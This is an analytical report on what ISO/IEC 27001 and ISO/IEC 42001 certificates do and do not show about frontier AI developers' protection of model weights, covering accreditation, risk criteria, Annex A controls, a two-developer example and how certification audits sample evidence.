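# ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 Certificates as Public Evidence of AI Developers' Security

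## What the two certificates are and why weight theft matters

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for how an organization manages information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 is one for how it manages artificial intelligence. A company that follows either standard can hire an independent firm to audit its practices against it. If the company passes, the firm issues a short certificate, which the company may publish. Several frontier developers (companies whose AI models are among the most capable or close to it) hold such certificates and point customers and the public to them.

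Outsiders have little evidence besides these certificates for judging whether a developer's models are safe from theft. The developer can say that its security is good, but it cannot prove this by publishing a full account of its defences, because the account would also help thieves. RAND (2024), a US nonprofit research organization, accepts in its study of model security that developers hold a good deal of information they cannot responsibly share. It also argues that policymakers need some common understanding of how a company's measures translate into actual security, because a failure could do harm far beyond the company.

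Events at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 illustrate the difficulty. In *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, The Indian Express reported that staff had complained to the company's leaders of controls so lax that foreign governments could learn about its technology fairly easily. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and nation-states. Both accounts could be partly true. The article also reports that in August the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure. Readers cannot settle the matter, because the critics mostly speak anonymously and about the past, and the company has an interest in its own answer. A certificate comes from a third party and is too brief to help an attacker. Its value as evidence depends on what the third party examined.

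### Model weights and their theft

Model weights are the learned numbers that determine what a trained model can do. CBS News reports in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that they number in the billions. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well, and the resulting files can total terabytes for a frontier model. Weight theft is the unauthorized copying of those files by an outsider, an insider or a state.

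RAND gives two reasons to focus on protecting a model's weights. The first is that they combine everything that went into the model, including the data, the algorithmic improvements and the computing power, for which RAND cites reported costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival would need all of these inputs to reproduce the weights, but none of them to steal the weights. The second is that weights are practical to protect. They are large and stored in known places, and most uses of a model do not require anyone to read the whole file, so a developer can put narrow, copy-resistant interfaces around it. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), contrasts weights with research know-how, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories and cannot be confined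 to a few servers.

Weight theft is serious because the developer cannot undo it. A company can disable a stolen password by changing it, but it has no similar way to disable a copied model. According to RAND, a thief needs only two more things to run the copy: computing power for inference (running a finished model) and the model's architecture (the structure its designers fixed before training). RAND estimated in 2024 that inference cost under half a cent per thousand tokens, where a token is a fragment of a word. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief may be able to infer it from them.

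The developer's ordinary safeguards also stop working once the weights are stolen. Staff can watch for misuse and close accounts while a model runs on the developer's own servers, but they cannot monitor a copy that runs elsewhere. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, but a person who holds the weights can alter them to remove the refusals. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that such safeguards are "effectively meaningless" once weights are open. He was speaking of models whose makers had published the weights on purpose, but a thief could remove the safeguards in the same way. PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of AI risks, groups released and leaked models together in its entry *Non-decomissionability of models with open weights* because the developer cannot withdraw either kind from use.

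RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

A stolen model gives a competitor only a short commercial lead, because newer models overtake it and freely available ones are catching up. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the open-weight model Kimi K3, claims results close to the frontier, though it concedes that the model still trails the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. A stolen model's age matters less for public safety, because a model that can help someone carry out a serious attack can still do so after a better one appears. Theft is not a concern when developers publish their weights, and RAND leaves such models out of its analysis because guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing.

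### Management systems and what it means to certify one

Both certificates concern a management system. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the document that contains ISO/IEC 42001, defines a management system as the interacting elements of an organization that establish its policies and objectives, together with the processes for achieving them. It includes structure, roles, planning and daily operation, and is not a piece of software. Auditors certify an information security management system (ISMS) under ISO/IEC 27001 and an AI management system (AIMS) under ISO/IEC 42001. Management system standards share clause numbers and core definitions, so a company can run both systems as one.

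Suppose a developer's rule is that only a few named engineers may read the weights. A product tester would measure whether the access software blocks everyone else. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to attempt a break-in, would try to get the weights anyway, perhaps by stealing an engineer's credentials or finding a forgotten backup. The auditor of a management system asks whether someone assessed the risk, who is responsible for the rule, whether staff follow it, and what happens when they find that it has failed. According to the abstract of ISO/IEC 27001 (ISO/IEC, 2022), conformity means that the organization "has put in place a system to manage risks" to the security of its data, so it describes how the organization behaves and does not imply that an attacker would fail.

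This approach has an advantage over penetration testing, which only assesses security over a few days. If the testers fail to get in, their client learns little about its security months later, when the network will have changed and half the security team may have left. An organization that regularly assesses its risks and corrects the problems it finds has some prospect of staying secure through such changes. A company can also include penetration tests in its ISMS.

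The weakness is that the organization largely sets its own target. The shared vocabulary of these standards defines an objective as a "result to be achieved", and effectiveness as the extent to which an organization carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. A developer that plans to keep out ordinary criminals, and does so, is effective in this sense even if a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights. The requirements place some limits on this freedom, but they do not specify which attackers a developer must be able to stop.

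A second difficulty, specific to model weights, is that corrective action may come too late. ISO/IEC 42001 defines corrective action as action to eliminate the cause of a nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement) and prevent it from happening again. This is sensible for most information security failures, since an organization that learns from a small breach may avoid a large one. But if the first serious failure is the theft of a model's weights, corrective action can protect only later models.

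The AIMS certificate is the less direct evidence of the two. ISO/IEC 42001 covers the responsible development, provision and use of AI, and its introduction lists security as one concern alongside safety, fairness, transparency and data quality. Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate under this standard and described policies for ethical, secure and accountable development, testing, transparency towards users, and clear roles, but did not mention model weights.

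### Who vouches for whom

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote both standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), but it does not certify anyone or allow anyone to use its logo in connection with certification. The letters "ISO" on a certificate therefore do not mean that ISO did the checking. ISO defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. Accreditation is an independent body's formal recognition that a certification body operates according to international standards.

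Anthropic's announcement of 13 January 2025 shows the whole chain. ISO and IEC published the requirements, and the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an American accreditation body, accredited a private firm, Schellman Compliance, as a certification body. Schellman audited Anthropic's AIMS and issued the certificate, which Anthropic put in its online Trust Center for the public to read. Accreditation recognises the auditor's competence, and the certificate gives the auditor's judgement about the developer. The public sees that judgement without the evidence behind it.

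Accreditation matters because the developer chooses its own auditor. ISO advises companies to evaluate several certification bodies before choosing one, so auditors compete for business from the firms they judge. Accreditation bodies are supposed to keep auditors honest despite this. *ISO accreditation vs ISO certification*, by DNV, itself a certification body, explains that accreditation bodies normally audit certifiers every year and can withdraw their recognition. It adds that members of the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), the association of accreditation bodies, must treat one another's accreditations as equivalent, which allows a certifier to work across borders. The IAF closed on 1 January 2026, and a new body, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, has taken over its role.

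Certifiers have their own standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers bodies that certify management systems of any kind, and ISO/IEC 27006-1 adds requirements for those that certify an ISMS. ISO (2024) explains that the latter is needed because "to trust the certificate, one must trust the certifier." ISO charges outsiders 196 Swiss francs to read these rules. ISO/IEC (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, the additional requirements for bodies that certify an AIMS, in July 2025, about six months after Anthropic announced its certificate. ANAB and Schellman were therefore working before the specialized rules were final, though this does not make the certificate a bad one, since the general rules already applied.

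Accreditation is not compulsory either. Each certification body decides whether to seek it, according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*. ISO holds that a certifier without accreditation is not necessarily disreputable. The IAF was stricter. In *Self-Certification Is Not a Real Thing* (2017), it wrote that a quality management system counts as certified only if the certificate comes from an independent, accredited body. The IAF represented accreditation bodies and so had a stake in the question, but its rule is safer for an outsider because, without accreditation, nobody in the chain has checked the certifier. Readers can look up accredited certificates in IAF CertSearch, a public database that excludes unaccredited ones, according to ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification*.

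### How the standards came about

ISO/IEC 27001 began as a British standard, BS 7799. According to O'Reilly's *ISO 27001*, a working party of the UK Department of Trade and Industry and leading British companies started work in 1992, and the first version appeared in February 1995. It was only a code of practice with advice on security measures. An organization could invite an independent inspector to compare its practices with the advice, but inspectors were not accredited under any scheme, so there was no formal certification. A substitute scheme called c:cure became available in April 1997.

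Certification in the modern sense needed a set of requirements that an organization either meets or does not. BS 7799-2, the second part of the standard, provided them. Sources disagree about the year it appeared. Humphries (2024), in *Celebrating the outreach of information security management standards*, gives 1997, while Packt's *ISO 27001's origin* gives 1999. Humphries, who led the international working group on the standard, counts 2024 as the 25th year of accredited certification, which also points to a start in 1999. ISO adopted the first part, the code of practice, as ISO 17799 in December 2000. The British Standards Institution revised the second part in 2002, and it became ISO/IEC 27001 in 2005. New editions followed in 2013 and October 2022, and the current edition received its first amendment in February 2024.

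ISO/IEC 42001 is much newer. A joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on artificial intelligence prepared it, and the two organizations published the first edition on 18 December 2023. It became a European standard in 2026, and the Slovenian standards institute published its national version that May (SIST, 2026). Auditors of an AIMS can therefore draw on less than three years of practice, compared with a quarter of a century for auditors of an ISMS.

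### How many organizations hold a certificate

ISO's annual survey counts valid certificates issued by accredited certification bodies. The 2016 edition counted 33,290 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates (ISO, 2017). The 2024 edition, as reproduced in GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), counted 96,709, covering 179,877 sites. Of these certificates, 4,260 were in the United States.

The same document shows a misleading rise of 104 per cent in a single year, from 47,291 in 2023. Kline points out in *ISO 9001 Certification Number* that China did not report for 2023. The largest national total for ISO/IEC 27001 in 2024 is 33,359, which is almost certainly China's. Without it, the count rises from 47,291 to 63,350, or by about a third. Changes in reporting may explain part of that rise too, since ISO (2014) has long warned that the survey's numbers fluctuate from year to year.

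The totals show that ISO/IEC 27001 certificates are not rare. IEC (2022) describes the requirements as generic and applicable to organizations of every type, size and nature, and 622 of the certificates in the 2024 survey belong to the textile industry. A certified frontier developer has met the same requirements as a certified textile manufacturer, though its list of risks is presumably very different. It is harder to say how common AIMS certificates are, because the 2024 survey has no entry for ISO/IEC 42001.

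## What ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 require

Nearly all the requirements in ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 concern how an organization makes decisions about risk rather than what it decides, so a textile manufacturer and a frontier AI developer can meet the same ones. ISO/IEC 27001 requires a series of steps that starts with defining which information is covered and ends with someone accepting the remaining risks. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a similar series for the effects of AI systems.

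### The structure the two standards share

After three preliminary clauses, both standards set out their requirements in clauses 4 to 10, which cover the same subjects in the same order. An organization that claims conformity to ISO/IEC 27001 cannot leave out any requirement in these clauses (ISO/IEC, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, 2022).

Clause 4, on context, requires the organization to identify the circumstances that affect its management system, who has an interest in the system, and which of their requirements it will address. The organization then sets the system's scope. Clause 5 requires top management to issue a policy, provide resources and assign responsibilities. If the scope covers only part of an organization, ISO/IEC 42001 defines "top management" as the people who direct that part, so the head of one division may take on these duties instead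 of the chief executive.

Clause 6 covers planning, including deciding how to deal with each risk. Clause 7 covers the support the plans need, such as money, competent staff and documents. For instance, an engineer who works with model weights must know the security policy, and the developer must keep evidence that the engineer is competent. Clause 8 requires the organization to carry out its plans. Clause 9 requires it to measure the results, audit itself and have management review the findings, and clause 10 requires it to correct what went wrong and keep improving. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes this as the Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle, which ISO/IEC 42001 shares with ISO/IEC 27001 and the quality standard ISO 9001.

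The clauses are short but contain many obligations. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) splits clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 into 159 requirements that an assessor could check one at a time. Much of the work results in documents, and ISO27001security, a website about the standards, counts 14 items of documentation that ISO/IEC 27001 explicitly requires for certification. A developer could hardly produce all of this unless someone had thought about security systematically, which is useful for an outsider to know even without knowing how strong the defences are.

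### From the scope to a list of risks

A developer that follows ISO/IEC 27001 first sets the boundaries of its information security management system (ISMS). To do so, it must consider its circumstances, the requirements of interested parties, and where its work depends on other organizations. These dependencies matter if the developer rents computers from a cloud company, because its model weights are then stored on machines that the cloud company maintains.

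ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organization to look for risks only to information within the scope of its information security management system (ISMS). That scope may cover the whole organization or only certain functions or sections of it. If a developer's ISMS covers a chat service but not the computers on which the developer trains its models, the standard does not require the developer to assess the risk of theft from those computers.

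Next the developer sets its risk criteria, including the acceptance criteria that determine which risks it will tolerate. ISO/IEC 27001 contains no figure, scale or minimum for these. One company might accept any risk with an expected loss below a million dollars a year, and another any risk that its staff rate as medium or lower.

The developer then identifies risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its information. Weight theft compromises only confidentiality, because the developer still has the file and the model still works. An intruder who altered the weights to plant a hidden behaviour would compromise their integrity, and one who deleted them would compromise their availability. Each risk needs an owner, normally a manager with the authority to deal with it. The developer estimates each risk's consequences and likelihood, sets a level of risk, and compares that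 level with its criteria to decide what to treat first.

The likelihood assigned to a risk must be "realistic", and repeated assessments must produce consistent, valid and comparable results. A company that rated theft as likely one year and negligible the next, with no change in its circumstances, would struggle to show this. But it is hard to judge whether a likelihood is realistic for the theft of model weights. As of 2024, RAND had counted one or two irreversible leaks of leading models, far too few to estimate how often a foreign intelligence service will try to steal a model or how often it will succeed. Two competent teams could arrive at very different likelihoods without either breaching the standard.

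It is also unclear whose losses the developer should count. In its rules for certifiers, ISO repeats a note from the standards' shared vocabulary that describes information security risk as involving threats that exploit weaknesses and so cause "harm to an organization". A developer that follows this wording will count lost revenue, a damaged reputation and a lost lead over rivals. It need not count harm that a thief might do to other people with the stolen model, except where that harm leads to lawsuits against the company or new regulation. The developer is free to count harm to outsiders more broadly, but the note does not cover it, even though such harm is much of the reason the public has an interest in weight security.

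### From treatment to acceptance

Risk treatment is the process of modifying a risk, and ISO lists many ways to do it. An organization can avoid a risk by giving up the activity that causes it, remove its source, make it less likely, or reduce its consequences. It can share the risk with others through contracts or insurance. It can also retain the risk by informed choice, or take on more risk to pursue an opportunity. Some of these options do little to protect model weights. Insurance, for example, might compensate the developer after a theft, but the thief would still have the model.

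After choosing how to treat its risks, the developer determines all the controls it needs to carry out those treatments. It may design the controls itself or take them from any source. It then compares them with Annex A, the list of controls at the back of ISO/IEC 27001, to verify that it has missed nothing necessary.

Annex A of the 2022 edition has 93 controls, against 114 in the 2013 edition. According to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*, the revision merged 56 old controls into 24 and added 11 new ones. These figures account for the whole difference, so the shorter list does not mean that ISO and IEC dropped any subject. The 93 controls fall into four groups:

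- organizational controls, such as security policies and agreements with suppliers;
- people controls, such as staff screening and training;
- physical controls, which protect buildings and equipment;
- technological controls, such as access restrictions, encryption and logging.

The additions include threat intelligence (gathering information about likely attackers) and data leakage prevention, both of which help protect model weights.

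A certified organization does not have to apply all 93 controls in Annex A. It can leave one out if it justifies the omission, and it can add others. The 2013 edition described Annex A as a comprehensive list, whereas the 2022 edition describes it as a non-exhaustive list of possible controls. DQS, a certification body, reads the new wording as confirming that organizations may select measures from other sources. A developer could therefore add a control specifically for model weights, such as a limit on how much data can leave the machines that hold them, but Annex A does not require this.

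The developer records the result in its Statement of Applicability, which must contain the necessary controls, the reasons for including them, whether the developer has implemented each one, and the reasons for excluding any control in Annex A. The developer does not have to state how strong a control is or which attackers it should stop. It can also list a necessary control that it has not yet implemented, provided that it makes this clear in the Statement.

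Finally, the developer writes a treatment plan. The risk owners must approve the plan and accept the residual risks, those that remain after treatment. ISO/IEC 27005, the guidance on managing information security risks, follows the same order. No step requires the consent of customers, governments or the public, although they may all bear part of the loss if a risk owner judges badly.

The organization therefore decides how strong each control is. For example, a company can meet a requirement to separate its networks with a firewall between the office and the servers, or with a building whose machines have no connection to the internet. Which one a developer needs depends on its own estimate of the risk and how much risk it will accept. The introduction to ISO/IEC 27001 describes the document as a means of assessing whether an organization can meet "the organization's own information security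 requirements".

There is a good case for this design. No single level of protection would suit both a frontier AI developer and a small textile company, and detailed technical rules would go out of date faster than committees could revise them. But some other standards do set levels. Surve and colleagues point to IEC 62443, a series for industrial control systems that addresses system architecture and includes security levels, and describe it as complementary to ISO/IEC 27001. A narrower standard can therefore be stricter about the strength of protection, but ISO/IEC 27001 is general, so its readers have to find out the level of protection some other way.

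### Two developers that both conform

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each list their model weights as an asset within the scope of their ISMS. Both score a risk by multiplying its likelihood by its consequence, each rated from 1 to 5. ISO/IEC 27001 permits this common method but does not require it. Alder plans to keep out criminals and accepts the risk from states, while Birch plans to keep out states too.

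| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it counts | Losses to the company | Losses to the company and the public |
| Highest score it accepts | 10 | 5 |
| Theft by criminals, before treatment | 4 × 4 = 16 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| Theft by a state, before treatment | 2 × 4 = 8 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| Treatment | Hardware login keys, encryption, access logs, a firewall | The same, plus isolated machines that can release only short text outputs |
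| Theft by criminals, after treatment | 2 × 4 = 8 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Theft by a state, after treatment | 2 × 4 = 8 (no specific treatment) | 1 × 5 = 5 |

Alder thinks that an intelligence service has more pressing targets and that a state is unlikely to compete with it for customers. The risk is already within Alder's limit, so the head of infrastructure, who owns the risk, accepts it. Birch thinks that states want its model badly, and it includes what they might do with the model in its assessment of the risk. It spends heavily on isolation, tolerates slower research, and accepts a much smaller remaining risk.

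Both developers can conform, since each has set criteria, assessed the risk, chosen treatments, compared its controls with Annex A and obtained the risk owner's acceptance. Their Statements of Applicability might look alike, because both would list access control, encryption, logging and network separation as implemented. Yet a capable state could perhaps take Alder's weights within months and would find Birch's much harder to reach.

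A stricter plan gives a developer more ways to fall short of it, so a record without nonconformities doesn't show that the developer's plan is demanding. Suppose an engineer at Birch connects the isolated machines to the office network and nobody notices. Birch has broken its own rule and has a nonconformity to correct. An engineer at Alder could make the same connection without breaking any rule, because Alder never planned to isolate its machines.

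A good auditor might reject Alder's estimate as too convenient. If a government agency had warned Alder that a foreign service was probing its network, a likelihood of 2 would be hard to defend as realistic. But Alder could concede the point and change its acceptance criteria, for example by accepting risks that would cost too much to reduce. ISO/IEC 27001 requires a company to have such criteria but does not limit how much risk they allow. Birch's figures also deserve some suspicion. Its likelihood of 1 rests on its own belief that isolation is effective against a state, and the risk assessment process does not require anyone to test that belief by attempting a theft.

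Outside requirements could force Alder to do more. Under clause 4, a company must determine the relevant requirements of interested parties, which can include laws, regulations and contracts, and its policy must include a commitment to satisfy those that apply to it. If a customer's contract required protection against foreign intelligence services, Alder could not simply accept the risk without breaking that commitment. The contract would then set the minimum protection, and the certificate would not show that this minimum existed.

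### What ISO/IEC 42001 adds for AI

ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same structure to AI systems. An organization must consider the intended purpose of the AI systems it develops, provides or uses, and determine its own role in relation to them. ISO/IEC's list of possible roles includes producers, who design, develop, test or operate AI systems; providers, who offer AI platforms, products or services to others; customers, including users; partners, such as data suppliers; people affected by the systems; and regulators.

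A frontier developer usually has at least three of these roles. It is a producer when it trains a model, a provider when it sells access to the model, and a user when its own engineers write code with it. These roles can determine which requirements and controls apply, and to what extent. A developer that defined its AIMS around its role as a provider could focus on the finished service and give less attention to training, which produces the weights. The scope clause in ISO/IEC 42001 is also looser than the one in ISO/IEC 27001, because it does not require the organization to consider where its activities depend on those of others.

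The organization must set AI risk criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify which risks are acceptable. Dhiman notes that the definition of unacceptable risk has to come from context, contract or law. A table from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, supports this reading. It maps NIST's AI risk framework to a late draft of the standard, and pairs the clauses on AI risk assessment and treatment with an item about choosing the level of risk management "based on the organization's risk tolerance". Alder and Birch could therefore differ as widely under ISO/IEC 42001 as under ISO/IEC 27001.

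ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organization to assess AI risks according to the field in which a system operates, its intended use, and the organization's own circumstances. Theft of model weights could be considered under the organization's circumstances. But a thief's use of a stolen model is not an intended use, and it takes place outside the developer's service. A developer could therefore consider all three factors carefully and still spend most of its effort on how its own customers use the model.

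The AI system impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 has no counterpart in ISO/IEC 27001. ISO/IEC defines it as a formal, documented process in which an organization identifies, evaluates and addresses the impacts on individuals, groups and societies. Because it explicitly counts harm to outsiders, the assessment could fill the gap that ISO/IEC 27001 leaves. A developer could ask what would happen if a hostile group ran its model without safeguards, and use the answer to justify stronger protection for the weights. However, the definition does not mention theft, and a developer could confine the assessment to the ordinary effects of its service, such as unfair decisions or false answers.

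ISO/IEC 42001 also requires a Statement of Applicability. A note to the term's definition requires the document to reflect all identified risks and the controls that address them. ISO/IEC 27001's list of required contents includes the controls and the reasons for them, but not the risks. A Statement under ISO/IEC 42001 could therefore show whether a developer had identified theft of model weights as a risk. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports a widespread belief that the Statement is the most important document for certification.

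### The 38 controls for AI and what they leave out

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 contains 38 controls under nine objectives, and Annex B gives guidance on each control. The titles in the final draft, which ISO/IEC circulated in September 2023, show what the controls cover. The last column of the table gives the closest connection a developer could draw between each group of controls and the security of its weights. These connections are possible readings of the titles, which do not require any of them.

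| Group | Controls | Subjects | Closest connection to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | AI policy, its review, its alignment with other policies | Link to the security policy |
| Internal organization | 2 | Roles, reporting of concerns | Staff can report lax security |
| Resources | 5 | Documentation, data, tools, computing, people | Record of the machines that hold the weights |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Process, records, effects on individuals and society | Harm from a stolen model |
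| Life cycle | 9 | Design, testing, deployment, monitoring, event logs | Logs that could reveal copying |
| Data | 5 | Acquisition, quality, provenance, preparation | None |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | User documentation, external reporting, incidents | Notice of a theft |
| Use of AI systems | 3 | Responsible use, intended use | None |
| Third parties and customers | 3 | Division of responsibilities, suppliers, customers | Duties of a cloud supplier |

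None of the 38 titles contains the word "security" or mentions access, encryption or model weights. The guidance under a title can cover more than the title does. For example, guidance on monitoring a model in operation might include looking for signs of an attack. But the list as a whole is about building and running AI systems responsibly, and a developer could apply every item on it while leaving the weights poorly guarded.

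Annex C of ISO/IEC 42001 lists eleven objectives that an organization might adopt for its AI systems, including security, fairness, privacy and safety. The annex is informative, so an organization need not adopt any of them. It also lists seven sources of risk, such as hardware problems and the level of automation, but no heading in that list refers to attackers.

These omissions are reasonable if the two standards divide the work between them. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 tells organizations to focus on features unique to AI, and the theft of large files predates AI, even if model weights are a new kind of asset. Annex D discusses how to integrate an AIMS with other management systems. myctrl.tools' *Alignment with other organizational policies*, an entry in an online catalogue of controls, also suggests this division. It links the control of that name to MEASURE 2.7, the item in the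 NIST framework on the security and resilience of AI systems. On this reading, a developer deals with security partly by aligning its AI policy with its existing security policy. ISO/IEC 27001 then covers who may read the weights, how the developer encrypts them and who can enter the server room.

However, an AIMS certificate does not guarantee that anyone has addressed those matters. The only other document required to apply ISO/IEC 42001 is ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI terms, so a developer could conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without being certified under ISO/IEC 27001.

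### What Anthropic said its certificate validates

When Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, it wrote that the certificate independently validates that it has a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate the potential risks of its AI systems. It named four key elements, all of which correspond to something in the standard, though some match the text more closely than others.

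The claim about established roles, responsibilities and oversight matches the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 most closely. Clause 5 requires top management to assign and communicate responsibilities, and clause 9 requires internal audits and management reviews. An organization cannot leave these clauses out, so a valid certificate implies that somebody at Anthropic is responsible for the AI management system and that management reviews it.

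Anthropic also mentioned transparency measures that provide "appropriate information to users and stakeholders". This phrase fairly describes the four Annex A controls on information for interested parties, which include documentation for users and the communication of incidents. But a company can exclude an Annex A control if it gives a reason, and it largely decides what information is appropriate. A developer could satisfy the controls while telling the public very little about how it protects its weights.

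Anthropic's claim of rigorous testing and monitoring, to verify that systems behave as intended and to address negative impacts, goes further than the control titles in ISO/IEC 42001. The standard has controls for verification and validation, monitoring in operation, and assessing impacts, but their titles don't indicate how demanding the tests must be, so "rigorous" is Anthropic's own description. Tests of whether a model behaves as intended also don't show whether someone can copy it.

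A company can conform to requirements even when its practices are immature. Surve and colleagues assessed an invented operator of autonomous vehicles against their 159 requirements and also scored how mature each practice was, for instance whether the operator monitored and improved it. The operator conformed in 89.9 per cent of the entries in the audit record, but only 34.3 per cent of those conforming entries were rated high assurance. Under other definitions of high assurance, the figure ranged from 22.4 to 46.2 per cent. Because the data are synthetic, the result does not show how often real companies conform with immature practices.

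Only the remaining element refers to security. Anthropic listed policies and processes to ensure that it designs, develops and deploys its systems in an "ethical, secure and accountable manner". ISO/IEC 42001 requires an AI policy, and its controls cover responsible design, development and deployment. But "ensure" is too strong, because the standard's definition of a control includes a note that controls may not always have their intended effect. "Secure" is also vague, because security is an optional objective in an informative annex and the organization sets its own objectives. The word could mean that Anthropic protects its weights from theft, that it protects customers' data, or that its models resist manipulation by users. Surve and colleagues write that conformity assessment under ISO/IEC 42001 does not validate the technical security of the systems that the organization governs.

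## How a certification body audits and decides

A certification body audits a management system under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for this work, and then decides whether to issue a certificate. Suppose Birch, the invented developer that isolates its model weights, has 2,000 staff and wants a certificate for its information security management system (ISMS). If Birch succeeds, the certificate will normally last three years, and auditors will return every year.

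### Application and scope

Birch applies to a certification body of its choice. According to IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a summary of the rules by an American accreditation body, Birch must state the scope it wants and describe its sites, processes and resources. It must also identify any outsourced work that could affect conformity and any consultants who advised it on the management system. The certification body checks whether it is competent to do the audit and whether anything threatens its impartiality, then accepts or declines the application.

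The question about consultants is meant to keep a firm from auditing its own advice. HKAS, Hong Kong's accreditation service, also asks certification bodies in its *Management System Checklist (for ISMS certification)* (2025) whether they carry out internal security reviews for the client, and whether they are independent of whoever does the client's internal audits. These rules reduce conflicts of interest but cannot remove them, because Birch still chooses and pays the certification body.

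The certification body settles the scope of the audit after discussing it with Birch, and must conclude in its report whether the scope of certification is appropriate. An auditor could object, for example, if Birch left out the team that administers the servers it wants to certify. But ISO/IEC 27001 lets a company certify only some of its functions, so an auditor could hardly insist that Birch include its training computers just because the public cares about them.

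Before the audit, the certification body must ask whether Birch will withhold any information from the auditors because it is sensitive. For example, a developer might well not want outsiders to see exactly how it isolates its weights. HKAS requires the certification body to determine whether it can audit the ISMS adequately without this information. If it cannot, the audit has to wait until the two sides arrange access.

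Birch also learns the auditors' names in advance, may object to any of them, and agrees the dates. This is normal for a commercial audit, but it gives staff time to update records and fix obvious faults, so the auditors may find fewer faults than an intruder would on an ordinary day.

### Stage 1 and stage 2

The initial audit has two stages. Stage 1 is mostly about documents and readiness. The auditors read Birch's risk assessment, Statement of Applicability and policies. They check that Birch understands the standard and is planning and carrying out internal audits and management reviews. They also tell Birch about any areas of concern that could become nonconformities in stage 2, so that it can deal with them first. If the problems are serious, the certification body may repeat stage 1 or postpone stage 2.

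In stage 2, the auditors visit Birch's premises to evaluate whether it has put the management system into practice and whether the system is effective. They look at how Birch controls its operations, measures its performance against its objectives, and audits itself. They judge Birch against the requirements of ISO/IEC 27001 and the processes Birch has defined for itself.

The auditors can question the risk assessment. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 27006 (2007)* (2010), a reprint of the first edition of the international rules for ISMS auditors, required certification bodies to make the client show that its analysis of threats was "relevant and adequate" for its operations. According to a note, the client was responsible for setting the criteria for significant risks. An auditor could therefore challenge Alder's view that theft by a state is unlikely, but could not replace Alder's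 limit for acceptable risk with a stricter one.

ISO and IEC have since revised these rules in ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024, the current edition. Watkins (2024), in *Updated ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 giving confidence in certification*, describes it as a limited revision of the 2015 edition that left the requirements for conducting audits largely unchanged. He co-edited the standard, so he knows the text well but has an interest in people trusting it.

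### How an auditor checks a control

Suppose that one of Birch's controls allows only 40 named engineers to read the weights. The auditor starts with the written rule, because Birch's own procedures define how the control should work. The 2007 edition describes four kinds of evidence that it does work:

- **Observation.** The auditor looks at the settings on the system that stores the weights, or tries the door of the server room to see whether it is locked.
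- **Records.** The auditor compares the list of accounts that can read the weights with the approvals that managers signed.
- **Interviews.** The auditor asks an engineer how people get access, and then checks whether the answer is correct.
- **Direct testing.** The auditor asks an employee who is not on the list to try to open the files.

The 2007 edition rates observation by the auditor as the best evidence. It also contains a table that advises auditors on each control in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001. For backups, the table suggests trying a recovery. For user accounts, it suggests comparing a sample of employees and contractors with the authorizations for all their access rights.

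The table also indicates when auditors should inspect systems directly, for example by reviewing settings or the results of testing tools. It recommends this for access restrictions on information and for the removal of access rights when people leave. But for the isolation of sensitive systems and the prevention of information leaks, it rates inspection as "possible", which it defines as usually not necessary. An auditor who followed this advice might accept network diagrams and interviews as evidence of isolation, which is Birch's main defence against a state. The 2024 edition updates the table to match the 2022 controls, and the ratings may have changed. The table is guidance in both editions, so auditors can do more than it recommends.

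### How auditors draw samples

Auditors cannot check everything, so they take samples. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires appropriate sampling but does not set a sample size. Every audit report must carry a disclaimer that the audit relied on a sample of the available information.

A small sample can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose that 20 of Birch's 2,000 user accounts have access rights they should not have. An auditor who checks 20 accounts at random has about an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, and would need to check about 280 accounts for a 95 per cent chance. If only one account has excess rights, a random sample of 20 has a 1 per cent chance of including it.

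The auditor can do better by sampling from the accounts that matter most. If the faulty account is among the 40 that can read the weights, checking 20 of those will find it half the time. Sampling is a reasonable way to judge whether a process usually works, because a badly run process produces many errors. But a thief may need only one error, and sampling is poor at establishing that there are none.

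Auditors may also sample sites, but IAS explains that this is appropriate only where the sites carry out the same activity. The 2007 edition required the certification body to select a representative sample, partly at random, and to visit every site with significant risks before issuing a certificate. If Birch's scope included the data centre that holds its weights, auditors following these rules would have to visit it, but they could sample among similar sales offices.

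### Why the auditor does not attempt a break-in

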